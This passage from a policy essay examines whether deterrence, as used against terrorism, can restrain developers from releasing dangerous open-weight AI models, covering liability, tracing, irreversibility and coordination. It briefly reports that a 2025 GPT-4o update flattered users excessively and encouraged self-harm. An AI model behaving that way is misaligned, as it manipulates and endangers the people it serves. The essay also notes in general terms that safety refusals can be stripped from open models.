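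Existing proposals leave much of this open. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against other people, which differ from crimes that a user intends. A House Democrat has drafted a separate bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

#### What investigators can learn

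Investigators would have to work out who made the material in a nuclear bomb. They often know who made the original version of an open model, because the developer published it under its own name, but they are less likely to know which model a criminal used.

If the police seize a computer with the model on it, they can compare its parameters with those of published models. A lightly modified copy will usually resemble the original closely. This helps much less if someone trained a new model on the original's answers, because the two need not share any parameters. Often the police will have only the product of the crime, such as malicious software, which may hold no reliable sign of which model helped write it, or whether any did. According to Casper and colleagues, basic technical problems in tracing the origin and use of open models remain unsolved.

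Even if investigators knew for certain which model a criminal had used, that might not show that the developer's decision to publish it mattered. If ten published models could have given the same help, each developer can truthfully say that the criminal would probably have used another model if that developer had withheld its own. Terrorist financiers can make a similar excuse, but a group can spend a donor's money only once, while any number of criminals can use the same model.

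The law can avoid much of this difficulty by punishing careless conduct regardless of the outcome, as the police do when they fine a speeding driver who has hit nobody. It can penalize a developer for skipping a required test without proof of a later crime, but it has to specify which models require the test.

### One release cannot be undone

In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, updated its GPT-4o model. Outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose parameters OpenAI published. People were downloading it more than three million times a month, and OpenAI had no reliable way to stop anyone from using or sharing the copies.

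Governments have the same problem. They cannot get a published model switched off for everyone, as they can with a closed one. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, another American AI company, that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to two of its closed models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

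Cumulative deterrence relies on repetition, but a single failure to deter an AI developer may be enough to cause serious harm. If a developer publishes a model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, a harsh penalty may frighten other developers, but anyone who wants the model can already get it.

The scholars' lower standard, which counts partial success, does not work here either. Suppose 20 independent groups could each publish the virus model, and a policy has a 95 percent chance of deterring each one. The chance that at least one group publishes it is still about 64 percent (1 − 0.95²⁰).

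If the 20 groups were instead terrorists who would each have carried out one similar bombing, the same policy would cut the expected number of bombings from 20 to one, and the expected harm by 95 percent. With the models, the first release gives criminals most of what all 20 would have given them, so the policy reduces the chance of that harm only from 100 percent to 64 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of preventing any release, the policy would have to deter each group with a probability of about 99.7 percent.

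The result depends heavily on how many groups have the means:

| Groups able to publish the model | Chance that none does, if each is deterred with 95% probability | The same, with 99% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 3 | 86% | 97% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |

The calculation also assumes that the groups decide independently. If the same things influence all of them, such as a testing standard they all respect or a website they all use to share files, they are more likely to hold back together. If all 20 always made the same choice, the chance that none publishes would be 95 percent.

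#### How many groups have the means?

Training a model near the frontier still takes so many advanced chips that the number of groups able to do it may be closer to three than to 20. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. The Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights* adds that people who download a model can use it but cannot improve on it the way a leading company could.

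This reply is strong if the danger comes from training a new model, but weaker if it comes from altering an existing one, which takes far less computing. The second number depends partly on what the few large developers publish. Casper and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers removed texts related to biological weapons from the training data, and the resulting model had much less knowledge of the subject. Adding knowledge that a model never had takes more work than removing its refusals, so if large developers filtered their data well, far fewer people could give an open model expert knowledge of viruses. But one attempt to filter data for gpt-oss was ineffective, and filtering may not suit hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

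#### Is the harm really all or nothing?

The contrast with terrorism simplifies both terrorism and AI development. The harm from terrorism is not always proportional to the number of attacks, since one nuclear explosion could kill more people than all the car bombs in history. The Bush administration worried about such an attack in 2002, and the release of an extremely dangerous open model is comparable to it in this respect.

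The full harm from a release may also take time to appear. The lag between the best closed and open models gives defenders some time to prepare for what open models will be able to do. Deterring 19 groups out of 20 could lengthen that time if the last one would have published later than the others. Astral Codex Ten argues that AI will double the effectiveness of a biological attack before it multiplies it by 1,000, so governments will see small disasters first and react. It concedes that such attacks are rare and AI progress is fast, so a small disaster may not come first. Governments that did react could stop further releases, but the models already published would remain available.

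### Nobody can promise restraint for everyone

The Moro Islamic Liberation Front could accept an offer because it had leaders who negotiated, gave orders and expelled militants who refused to comply. Open-model developers as a group have no such leaders. If a government offered money and legal protection in return for restraint, a well-known laboratory might accept, but its promise would not bind other developers.

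Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025, when Anthropic judged that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. The Chinese company DeepSeek had published the parameters of R1, which scored higher than Opus 4 on combined benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure the risk that worried Anthropic, so R1 may have been less dangerous. Either way, Anthropic's caution did not limit what DeepSeek could publish.

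The developers also want different things, so no single offer would suit them all. Özcan and colleagues list a belief in open science, a wish to widen access, the hope that outsiders will find safety problems, and business strategy, since a free model can increase demand for a company's other products. Government-funded testing might satisfy someone who cares about access, but it would matter less to a company that publishes to undercut a competitor.

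A breakaway group is also more dangerous among AI developers than in an insurgency, because a programmer who rejects an agreement about a published model can leave with a complete copy of it. Militants who reject a peace deal have to find weapons, money and a place to hide.

Developers' lack of a leader is a bigger obstacle to bargaining with them than to enforcing ordinary rules. Governments deter millions of people from cheating on their taxes without negotiating with anyone who speaks for taxpayers. That works because the state can tolerate some cheating, but violations are harder to tolerate when a released model can't be recalled.

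Many of the most capable open models also come from companies with known leaders, whom a state can threaten or make offers to. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on October 22, 2026, an account linked to Chinese state media said two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad. This suggests that both companies will follow a procedure. Governments can also talk to each other. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), China and the United States set up a dialogue on advanced AI in September, with a channel for reporting incidents. These measures don't reach a volunteer who modifies a model at home, but they could influence which models are available to that volunteer.

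A bargain also needs a government whose promises last. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, noted that President Xi Jinping had endorsed both openness and "security and controllability" in the same speech, and that China had not decided how to balance them. In the United States, some lawmakers were telling developers that open models were a national asset, while others were saying that the government should be able to block dangerous ones. A developer who gives up a release under one policy may reasonably wonder whether the next policy will reward that decision.

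### Developers who believe they are doing good

Deterrence by delegitimization is hard to use here, because many supporters of open models think withholding them is shameful. They believe that a few companies should not decide what everyone else may do with a powerful technology, and that people need open models to defend themselves against criminals who will get them anyway. More than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta, signed a letter supporting open-weight AI in 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten. If the government prosecuted a developer for releasing a model, that developer might become a hero to supporters of open models.

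Threats could also destroy cooperation that governments need. After DeepSeek published R1, independent researchers could study the safety of a model close to the frontier without asking anyone's permission. People from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Hugging Face and the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, worked on Casper and colleagues' paper, which has 22 authors. If officials treated open developers as suspected terrorists, engineers at a company such as Hugging Face would have less reason to report a worrying model or help design a test. The relatives and neighbours of young militants face a similar choice about whether to help the police, but most of their community at least agrees with the police that bombing is wrong.

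The post on Astral Codex Ten makes a political version of this objection. It predicts that open models will do some harm and probably cannot last, but it recommends against trying to ban them now. Open models have many supporters who are "totally convinced of the righteousness of their cause", so a campaign for an early ban would use up all the goodwill that AI safety advocates have and still fail. The post recommends waiting until a first, limited disaster changes people's minds. Its forecast of the politics is reasonable, but waiting relies on the first disaster being limited.

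A ban in one country might also achieve little beyond causing resentment. An article in Just Security argued that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China's progress, and would push governments, universities and start-ups towards Chinese models. Most of these organizations cannot afford to train their own models, and many cannot rely entirely on expensive closed ones.

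The objection is stronger against broad threats than against narrow rules that developers helped to write. Drug companies and aircraft makers also think their products do good, and they accept testing because their competitors are bound by the same rules and they can see what the tests are for. The objection hardly applies to someone who strips the safeguards from a model and sells it to criminals. Other developers have little reason to defend that person unless the government describes them in the same terms.
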